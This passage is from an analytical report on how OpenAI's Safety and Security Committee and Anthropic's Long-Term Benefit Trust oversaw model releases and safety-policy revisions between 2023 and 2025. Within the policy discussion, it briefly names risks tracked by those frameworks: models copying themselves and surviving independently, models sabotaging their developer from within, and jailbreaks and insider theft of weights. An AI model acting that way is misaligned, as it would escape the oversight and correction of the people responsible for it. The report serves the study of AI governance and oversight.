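Altman remained a director, so he would still be present if a disputed launch came before the full board. OpenAI announced no rule requiring him to leave the room when directors discussed the committee's concerns. He also remained chief executive, with the default right to decide on releases under the framework.

The committee also still depended on management for much of its information, a problem the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained about. Changing a committee's members does not by itself give it better information. The promised contact with safety staff could help, especially if members could question employees without their managers present, but OpenAI did not say whether they could. The Preparedness team's monthly reports to the directors were another possible check.

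Commentators disagreed about the new line-up. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman is leaving a key OpenAI board* (2024), the change answered earlier criticism by leaving only independent directors on the committee. But heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* said it was not entirely clear how the committee could be independent when every member also sat on OpenAI's board.

The committee's four members were independent of OpenAI's management, because none of them worked for the company, but they were not independent of the company itself, because they sat on its board. This is normal for a board committee, and being directors gave them more authority over management than outside advisers would have. But it also made them share responsibility for the company's finances and strategy. Time reported that OpenAI was raising money at a possible valuation of $150 billion, and that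 the deal might depend on changing its corporate structure. Directors considering whether to delay a flagship model would know what the delay could cost. Firstpost reported concerns that the committee might hesitate to do anything that seriously affected OpenAI's commercial ambitions.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, had already made a broader objection in *The Economist* in May. They argued that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", as Time recalled in September, and they wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Their argument applies equally to the May and September committees, because the board that gave the committee its powers could presumably take them away.

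### The review of o1

The first release the committee is known to have reviewed was o1, a series of models that spend more time reasoning before they answer. OpenAI launched an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In the launch post, OpenAI (2024) listed "board-level review processes, including by our Safety & Security Committee" among its safety measures.

Four days later, OpenAI said more specifically that the committee had reviewed the results of o1's safety evaluations and the criteria the company had used to judge whether the model was fit for launch. Reviewing the criteria is harder, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the tests are poorly chosen. On one of OpenAI's hardest tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100, compared with 22 for the earlier GPT-4o.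 Those scores alone might reassure a committee, but a member like Kolter, whose own research was about automating such attacks, could ask which attacks the test had left out.

It is not known whether anyone asked. OpenAI did not publish the committee's conclusions, the date or length of its review, or any conditions it attached to the launch. The model's release shows only that the committee did not stop the launch, which it may have had no reason to do.

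It is also unclear whether Altman took part in the review. OpenAI launched o1-preview four days before it announced the new committee, and it had listed him as a member as recently as 8 August. He may have stepped aside for the review, but OpenAI did not say so. If he took part, the committee's first known review of a release had the conflict of interest that his exit was apparently meant to remove. OpenAI announced the committee's authority to delay a release only after the launch, so the members may only have been able to advise the full board, which also reviewed the safety assessment.

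It is not entirely clear which model the committee examined. OpenAI referred to the "o1 release" on 16 September, when it had launched only o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. It published the system card for the full o1 in December. The September statement therefore can't be evidence that the committee examined the final version before its release.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had early access to a research version of o1, and by February 2025 they had evaluated the capabilities of both o1-preview and o1. The committee could have used their findings to check management's account, but OpenAI did not say whether the committee's members received them before the launch.

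### Authority over the Preparedness Framework

The duties OpenAI announced for the committee in 2024 did not include approving changes to the Preparedness Framework. The framework's beta version, which predated the committee and gave it no role in amendments, remained in force throughout the year.

Following a recommendation from the 90-day review, OpenAI said it would establish an "integrated safety and security framework" with clearly defined criteria for launching models, and that the committee would approve the framework. The company had already reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to begin putting it into practice.

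OpenAI did not explain how this integrated framework related to the Preparedness Framework. The recommendation to unify the company's safety frameworks suggests that the new document might absorb the old one or at least use its risk levels. But it could also have been an internal launch checklist that left the Preparedness Framework and its amendment procedure unchanged. OpenAI set no date for completing the integrated framework and did not promise to publish it.

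By February 2025 OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. In its update that month it did not mention the integrated framework or any role for the committee in approving the revision. The version published in April did not require the committee's approval for amendments either. Altman had left the committee but kept the power to change the rules it would use to judge OpenAI's launches.

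## Anthropic's Trust from its founding to the end of 2025

Anthropic's chief executive, unlike OpenAI's, cannot change the company's safety policy without getting the directors' approval and consulting the Trust. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and each time only three of the Trust's five seats were filled.

### The founding trustees

Anthropic had planned a body like the Trust since 2021, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time before then to test the legal structure and look for members. It named five trustees in September 2023. A sixth person joined in June 2025.

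| Trustee | Main position on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | In office at the end of 2025 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | September 2023 | By January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | By January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 |
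| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | In office at the end of 2025 |

Matheny runs RAND, a research institute that advises the US government on defence and other policy. Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Shah and Bahl lead organizations in global health and development, and Robinson's organization supported charities in the effective altruism movement. According to a May 2024 press report quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Anthropic's executives picked the five for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Anthropic had said that its board chose them. Both accounts can be right, since the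 chief executive and the president were also directors.

According to Anthropic, Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. There is no known evidence of a dispute.

Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". Eighteen months passed between Matheny's departure and Fontaine's arrival, and the other seat was still empty at the end of 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced the next trustee on 21 January 2026, 21 months after Christiano left, and also thanked Bahl and Robinson. The Trust therefore had all five members for only about three of its first 27 months.

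Suitable candidates may have been hard to find. Trustees must understand AI well and have no financial stake in Anthropic, and people who meet both conditions often work for organizations that study, advise or regulate AI companies. Matheny and Christiano both left because of such work.

Outsiders were slow to learn of the changes. In late May 2024 Stein-Perlman, who followed Anthropic's governance closely, read that Christiano had resigned and inferred that the other four trustees remained. He then corrected himself, because Matheny had left five months earlier. Anthropic later began listing its trustees and directors on a main page of its website, which makes changes easier to notice.

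### Richard Fontaine and the shift in expertise

From April 2024 to June 2025 the Trust consisted of Shah, Bahl and Robinson. All three had run large charitable organizations, but none was a specialist in AI safety or national security. Stein-Perlman, who described Matheny and Christiano as the two AI safety experts, called it "maybe quite concerning" that their successors might not come from the same field.

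Fontaine restored some of the expertise the Trust had lost. His think tank works on US defence and foreign policy. He had worked in Congress, the State Department and the National Security Council, and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to the growing importance of AI for national security. He was well qualified, for example, to question how Anthropic protects its models from foreign governments. He had no comparable background in alignment, so the Trust still had no successor to Christiano in that field at the end of 2025.

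In 2023 Anthropic said that the trustees would elect future members, but when Fontaine joined, it said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Fontaine mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, before his appointment. Such consultation gives executives some influence over who joins a body that is supposed to be independent of them, though candidates would normally meet them and the company may have intended to be consulted from the start.

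### The elections of Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings

The trustees' main power is to elect directors. Anthropic published a four-year limit for them to become able to elect a majority, but not the dates or funding milestones at which the number they could elect would rise.

The first director the Trust is known to have appointed to Anthropic's board was Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data infrastructure company Confluent. Longterm Wiki dates his appointment to 29 May 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder and chairman of Netflix, followed on 28 May 2025, according to *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board of directors* (2025).

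The press report that Stein-Perlman quoted in 2024 also gave a schedule. The Trust could elect one of five directors at the time, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. If Anthropic kept to this schedule, the trustees used their power more slowly than it grew:

| Date | Directors the Trust could elect | Directors it was known to have elected |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2024 | 1 | Kreps |
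| July 2024 | 2 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 | Kreps |
| End of May 2025 | 3 | Kreps, Hastings |
| End of 2025 | 3 | Kreps, Hastings |

Hastings joined the board ten months after the Trust could have filled a second seat. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board, about 17 months after the date in the schedule but well within the four-year limit.

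Stein-Perlman believes that the Trust gained control of a third seat, Daniela Amodei's, in November 2024 and left her in it, though he could not recall a clear source. If he is right, three of the five directors at the end of 2025 were already the Trust's choices. But Amodei, a co-founder and senior executive, had held her seat before the trustees controlled it, so they would have gained a formal majority without adding a third outsider.

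Kreps's election may also have been late. Anthropic originally planned for the committee to elect its first director in 2023, and if that date still applied to the Trust, the trustees missed it by at least five months. Anthropic announced Kreps two days after Stein-Perlman published his criticism. One commenter was about 75% confident that the company had timed the announcement to limit bad publicity, while another thought coincidence or internal pressure more likely. Recruiting a director in two days is implausible, so the post affected at most the timing of the announcement. The commenters' stronger complaint was that Anthropic still did not say whether the election had happened on schedule.

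Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* also announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The board therefore stayed at four members: Kreps, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wished that Anthropic had replaced Muehlhauser with somebody focused on safety.

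The trustees chose Kreps and Hastings, both known for building companies. Anthropic emphasized Kreps's experience scaling technology businesses and his value to its enterprise customers. It cited Hastings's 25 years as head of Netflix and his service on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Shah, speaking for the Trust, also mentioned Hastings's philanthropy and his commitment to addressing the challenges AI poses for society.

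Investors did not choose either man, and as experienced outsiders they may be better able to stand up to a founder than a researcher who has never sat on a corporate board. But neither was a specialist in the capability thresholds and security standards that Anthropic's board has to approve. Between April 2024 and June 2025, the trustees whom the company had to consult were not specialists in these subjects either.

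### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

Stein-Perlman argued on 27 May 2024 that the Trust might be much weaker than it looked, because a supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the required majority, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could overrule the trustees. He added that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew about it might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

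He also argued from the secrecy itself, saying he could hardly imagine that publishing the agreement, or at least the percentages, would do Anthropic much harm unless the details made the Trust look weak. This part of his argument is less convincing, since companies routinely keep agreements with their investors confidential. His demands were modest. He wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, disclose when the Trust had elected directors and announce any change to the Trust's powers, and he suggested that letting an independent auditor read the agreement might be enough. He accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and did not claim that it should have as much power as possible.

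Anthropic responded in the press report a few days later that Amazon and Google, its two best-known investors, owned no voting shares. They therefore could not elect directors, and their holdings would not count towards a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules. The same was true of the holders of Anthropic's Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed. A person familiar with the matter put Amazon's and Google's stakes at less than 15% each.

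This was a good answer to the fear that a large technology company would abolish the Trust to protect its investment, but it did not settle who could abolish it. Stein-Perlman welcomed the schedule for electing directors and said he no longer needed to see the milestones, but he asked who owned the voting shares and how that might change. This matters because excluding Amazon, Google and FTX's successors leaves a smaller group whose consent would be enough. If founders and employees held much of the voting stock, the people best placed to weaken the Trust would include the executives it was meant to check.

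Another participant in the discussion doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions if the Trust could make Anthropic stop development for months or years. Others replied that investors might consider a long pause unlikely, or accept the chance of a total loss for a high expected return. Somebody else suggested that Anthropic had designed the Trust to protect its leaders from shareholders' claims when they put safety before profit, but Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already lets directors do that.

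A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* took the legal point further, arguing that the board of such a corporation could dismiss the chief executive even if this greatly reduced the company's value, and would win in court if it had followed a reasonable process. The commenter still expected the Trust to provide no meaningful check in practice. Ozzie Gooen, replying to Stein-Perlman, thought that few governance bodies work well and that outsiders should assume mediocrity until they see substantial evidence otherwise.

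By the end of 2025, there was no publicly known case of stockholders overruling the trustees, or of the trustees doing something that stockholders had opposed.

### Version 2.0, October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, its first major revision, took effect on 15 October 2024. The original policy had used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for both models and safeguards, but from version 2.0 the term referred only to safeguards. All of Anthropic's models operated under ASL-2, the baseline, and a model that reached certain "capability thresholds" would need the stricter protections of ASL-3 or higher.

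The main changes were:

- **Autonomy.** A model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive independently would previously have triggered stronger safeguards. It would now only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3.
- **AI research.** A new threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company estimated that the "effective compute" behind leading models, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth within one year, roughly 1,000-fold, would cross the threshold.
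- **Evaluations.** Anthropic no longer relied on tests specified in advance. Staff would instead have to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.
- **Security.** The ASL-2 standard no longer included a commitment to protect against distillation attacks, in which outsiders use a model's answers to train a copy.

The change to evaluations also meant that the directors lost a role in setting the tests. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for it to be practical "to have our Board of Directors pre-approve evaluations". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would now decide whether the case for a model was strong enough. Before going ahead, they would share their decision and the supporting report with the board and the Trust, giving both bodies a fuller account of the results than before.

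The Trust also appears to have lost a regular source of information. Version 1.0, as Stein-Perlman quoted it, required the RSO to report to the board and the Trust every quarter and explicitly note any deficiencies in implementation. Version 2.0 provided for reports of non-compliance to the board but did not mention the Trust. The changelog refers to "new procedures related to internal governance" without listing this change. Anthropic may have continued to brief the trustees even though the policy no longer required it.

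Such reports would have been useful at the time, because Anthropic's first review of its own compliance found problems besides the late evaluations that led it to extend the testing interval. The company had replaced a specified test of autonomy without updating the policy, left out some standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. It judged that none of these problems had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

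A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that safeguards now depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan instead of predefined tests. Another participant replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the two men would only review a case for a model's safety that staff had already made. The critic withdrew part of the complaint but maintained that the old triggers were more objective, such as a model passing at least half of a set of tasks. Anthropic's changelog supports this point by describing the new approach as a replacement for "prespecified evaluations".

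Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) on the day version 2.0 took effect. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that he succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, so proposals would still come from two of the company's founders.

The board had four directors when it approved the revision: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Razavi and Kreps. If the chief executive already had the deciding vote in a tie, as loops reads the certificate of incorporation, the two Amodeis could have adopted the revision over the objections of both outside directors. There is no sign that the board split this way. The company also had to consult the trustees, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, who had not had an AI safety specialist among them for six months.

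Anthropic sought technical advice elsewhere, sharing its assessment methods with independent experts, the UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, which had hired Christiano. It made clear that their feedback was not an endorsement.

Version 2.0 kept the rule that the board approves changes "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". When Anthropic published version 1.0, it said that the board had formally approved the document. It did not say this in its announcement of version 2.0, and neither the announcement nor the changelog mentions consulting the trustees. Anthropic may well have followed its procedure, but outsiders have no evidence of this beyond the rule itself.

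In a footnote to the same clause, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Any such change would have to go through the board and the Trust. The trustees therefore had notice of an argument about competitors that became far more important in version 3.0.

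### Version 2.1, March 2025

In the next revision, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One example was a model that could enable a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class state bioweapons programme.

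It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model that could automate an entry-level researcher would require ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. One that dramatically accelerated AI progress would require at least ASL-4 security, which should protect against theft by states. This was clearer than version 2.0, in which Anthropic had only expected that something stronger than ASL-3 would be necessary.

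On its public page about the policy, Anthropic calls these "minor updates" and says it will reconsider its thresholds whenever it moves to a higher set of safeguards. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had also decided not to keep a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

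That may be right, but the old commitment had forced the company to plan ahead, and a reader of the public summary would not learn that it was gone. A trustee comparing the two full texts could have asked for a more prominent explanation. The Trust still had three members, and the board had the same four directors. The requirement for approval and consultation is worded the same in versions 2.0 and 2.2, and Anthropic recorded no change to it in between.

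### Version 2.2 and the security requirements, May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed only one footnote. The footnote defined which Anthropic employees the ASL-3 security standard had to prevent from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

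In version 2.0, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, it promised to protect against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covered anyone who had persistent access to those systems or could request temporary access, regardless of technical skill. The standard still listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, but it now excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

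Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threat that required ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The company considered this more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than from theft of the weights. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing them did not change the level of risk much. For AI research, it was more worried about models sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

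The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a comparison of likelihoods, but insiders remain a risk. A single employee who published the weights could permanently give everyone an unguarded model, whereas the company can fix a jailbreak after discovering it.

The change was short, but its timing made it more controversial. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, when all its models still operated under ASL-2. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. A company may discover which requirements are unrealistic only when it has to implement them, and changing the text openly is better than claiming to meet a standard it does not. But the timing is also consistent with Anthropic lowering the requirement because it found it could not meet it in time.

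The directors and trustees could have asked which explanation was correct, but Anthropic has not disclosed whether they did or how long they had to consider the change. The four directors and three trustees were the same as in October 2024. Hastings joined the board two weeks after the change took effect. Fontaine, whose background was most relevant to a question about espionage and model theft, joined the Trust in June.

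## The Preparedness Framework revision of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, seven months after Altman left the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It was the first full revision under a committee without any OpenAI employees. There is no record of anyone joining or leaving the committee between his departure and the revision.

In February, OpenAI had promised a revision "later this year" that would refine its risk thresholds and mitigation strategies. In the new document, it gave four reasons for the update. Its next models might be capable enough to create serious risks, so it had to plan safeguards further ahead. It was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep pace. More companies were building advanced models, and OpenAI wanted to share its latest thinking with them. It had also learned from a year of practice.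 These reasons explain the new testing procedures well but do little to explain the changes to the board's role.

### Persuasion and other risks OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is net new if nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021, and irremediable if no feasible measure could repair the damage. The criteria came partly from Meta's framework.

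OpenAI said that persuasion, one of the beta's four categories, did not meet the new criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. Under the beta, OpenAI would have rated a model High if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The company could not have released either model until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium. Version 2 sets no limit on persuasive ability.

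Goldman and Kahn (2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously considered this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

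The most specific objection came from thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He inferred that OpenAI had excluded persuasion because its harms were neither immediate nor beyond repair. He argued that the harm could be harder to undo than it looks, because people under the influence of a very persuasive model might not want to undo it. This is a good argument about the Critical level, but it applies less to ordinary propaganda.

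OpenAI also split up the model autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently to a list of "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. Under the beta, a model that could survive and replicate with minimal instruction counted as Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. In version 2, the suggested response is to start tracking the capability. OpenAI said it did not yet understand this threat well enough to treat it more strictly. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to the same list, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

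### Two thresholds instead of four levels

Version 2 keeps only two of the beta's four risk levels, High and Critical, as thresholds for a model's capabilities. OpenAI said it had removed the lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd description of Medium, which had been the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model, a limit the company had restated in February.

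The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so under both versions OpenAI can release a model with High capabilities if its safeguards work well enough. Even thezvi, who called the new wording a large retreat on the company's commitments, concluded that it was not a functional change. Goldman and Kahn, however, presented it as a loosening that let OpenAI release "high risk" models with appropriate precautions.

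The bigger change is how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the beta, it would repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model and compare the rating with a fixed limit. Now staff write a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called the old method flawed, with some justification. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on such tests, even if a jailbreak could easily restore its abilities.

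The new method is probably better engineering, but it is harder to oversee. A director with no technical background could see that a rating of high broke a rule requiring medium, but would need to understand the evidence for each safeguard to challenge a judgement that the remaining risk is sufficiently low. On the SSC, that task would fall mainly to Kolter.

Directors and outsiders also lost a way to follow gradual changes in risk. OpenAI had rated o1 as medium for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks. Under version 2, such a model would be classed only as below the High threshold. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the new text encourages OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities for severe harm. That is true, but the beta version also allowed OpenAI to release such models.

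Some of the thresholds moved as well:

- **Biology and chemistry.** A model that helped an expert develop any new threat used to count as High. Now the threat must be highly dangerous, in which case the model counts as Critical. A model that enabled anyone at all to create a known threat used to count as Critical and now counts as High. thezvi nevertheless thought these thresholds had become stronger overall.
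- **AI research.** A model that could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency, used to count as Critical. OpenAI now requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained speed-up, in which a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks. Because the speed-up must last for several months, thezvi calculated that at least three generations of models would pass before OpenAI could confirm it.

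In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman is moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the only tracked category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful aims of its own.

### The clause on competitors

The beta did not address what OpenAI would do if a rival was less careful. Under version 2, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

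- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasoned that a reckless competitor would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Neither man discussed the conditions in the remarks Goldman and Kahn quoted. thezvi did discuss them, and thought the clause created some good incentives because OpenAI would have to admit openly what it was doing. But he wanted OpenAI to name the other company and let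 a trusted third party compare the two sets of safeguards, because otherwise each company could claim that the other was the reckless one.

OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the clause does not require the SSC's agreement. Anthropic had reserved a similar option in October 2024, but using it would have required its board's approval.

Under another provision in version 2, the SAG also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a particular launch. A rival's behaviour can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any public acknowledgement. This provision received less attention but could matter more often.

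### What the committee and the board can do

Version 2 gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversight of management's decisions. The chief executive decides on the framework and individual releases. His decisions are subject to the committee's review but do not need its approval, and the full board can reverse them.

The document does not mention the committee's power to delay a release, which OpenAI had announced in September 2024 and repeated in February. There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew that power. Kolter said in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). "Request" is weaker than the "authority to delay" OpenAI had described, though Kolter may not have chosen the word carefully.

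The central sentence on oversight is almost the same in both versions, except that OpenAI replaced the board with the SSC. But it removed much of what surrounded that sentence in the beta:

| Provision | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | Chief executive or designee | Same |
| Power to reverse them | Full board | Same |
| Regular reports | Monthly report from the Preparedness team to the board | None specified |
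| Documents | Board receives them without asking | SSC has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Choice of SAG members | Management, in consultation with the board | Management |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, which the board can request | Outside testing if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
| Proposed amendments | SAG's chair shares the case with the board | SAG makes a recommendation to management |
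| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | A lower priority than continuous testing |
| Review of the framework | No fixed interval | At least once a year |

Under the revised framework, directors have to ask management for information they previously received automatically, in a monthly report directly from the staff who tested the models. This is a significant loss at a company whose former directors had complained that the chief executive kept them uninformed.

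The SSC may have had other sources of information. In September 2024 OpenAI had promised the committee regular technical reports and briefings on major releases, and Tech Monitor quoted a further promise of "periodic briefings" to the full board. If OpenAI kept these promises, directors may have lost little information. But OpenAI had made them in a blog post, so it could let them lapse without amending the framework.

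The governance entry in OpenAI's change log describes the SAG's role and presents the changes as a clarification. It omits the monthly reports, the automatic documents and the consultation on appointments. thezvi warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete, and he was right about its coverage of oversight.

Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they bind each person or group, from "allows" to "demands". They found that the chief executive may bypass risk evaluations and reject the SAG's advice, while the framework only "requests" oversight by the SSC. The wording supports their findings, since the SSC "can review" decisions and the board "may reverse" them. However, they wrote in September 2025 that Altman co-led the SSC, relying on an announcement from May 2024. He had left the committee a year earlier, so this part of their case against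 its independence is wrong.

OpenAI did add some checks. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The company also committed to investigating reported violations of the framework and taking corrective action on those it confirmed. These provisions may help staff hold management to account, but they do not provide information to the directors.

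### Reactions to the revision

Experts disagreed about whether the revision weakened the framework. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it and welcomed the clearer categories and the greater attention to models that might replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was "overall happy" with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

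The texts largely support Adler's account. Under the beta, OpenAI would test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. In version 2, OpenAI lists fine-tuning as an example of a step it might take if it planned to release a model's weights. The change log describes this part of the revision as more detail on testing.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it useful that companies explained their risk management openly, but she warned of a "troubling trend" if they gave risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

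The timing also drew suspicion, because OpenAI published version 2 right before releasing o3. thezvi feared that management would change any rules that got in its way. Nothing shows that this happened with o3. OpenAI said that none of its models so far could pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, which would mean that o3 did not need looser rules. The Decoder connected the update with reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety employee, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

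thezvi judged version 2 to be a step backwards on balance, although he credited OpenAI with being clear that the document committed it to very little. He had wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, management and the board each to have a veto over releases. Instead, he wrote, the decision was Altman's. He acknowledged that the board could reverse it, but pointed to what had happened to the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

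### Whether the committee examined the changes

There is no known public record of the committee's work on the revision. It has published no statement or minutes, and there are no reports of a dissent, a delay or changes by its members to a draft. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, mentions the SAG and management but not the committee or the board. OpenAI thanked "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers" for their contributions, which does not seem to refer to directors. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He did not discuss the April revision in the published interview.

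The closest thing to evidence that the Safety and Security Committee approved version 2 is OpenAI's September 2024 promise of an "integrated" framework, subject to the committee's approval. Version 2 partly fits that description, since it combines rules on misuse, misaligned models and security, and uses them to decide on launches. OpenAI did not call it the integrated framework, but if it was, the committee should have approved it.

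An independent committee may still have examined the changes and accepted them. None of its members worked for OpenAI, Kolter had the expertise to question the thresholds, and the committee had about nine weeks between the announcement of a revision and its publication. Board committees rarely publish their minutes, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that the members did nothing. But members who studied the draft closely might have objected to losing the monthly reports, unless they considered their own briefings a sufficient replacement.

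OpenAI probably told the committee about the revision, although no public document confirms this. The company had announced its plans in February and had promised the committee regular contact with its safety teams, and the new text describes the committee's powers. The members could have received a full draft weeks in advance or a short summary on the day, but the framework required neither. The fact that version 2 took effect doesn't show that they approved it, because it would have taken effect unless the full board intervened.

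## OpenAI's committee under the Foundation, October 2025 to December 2026

At the end of October 2025, six months after revising its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise enough capital for its goals, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

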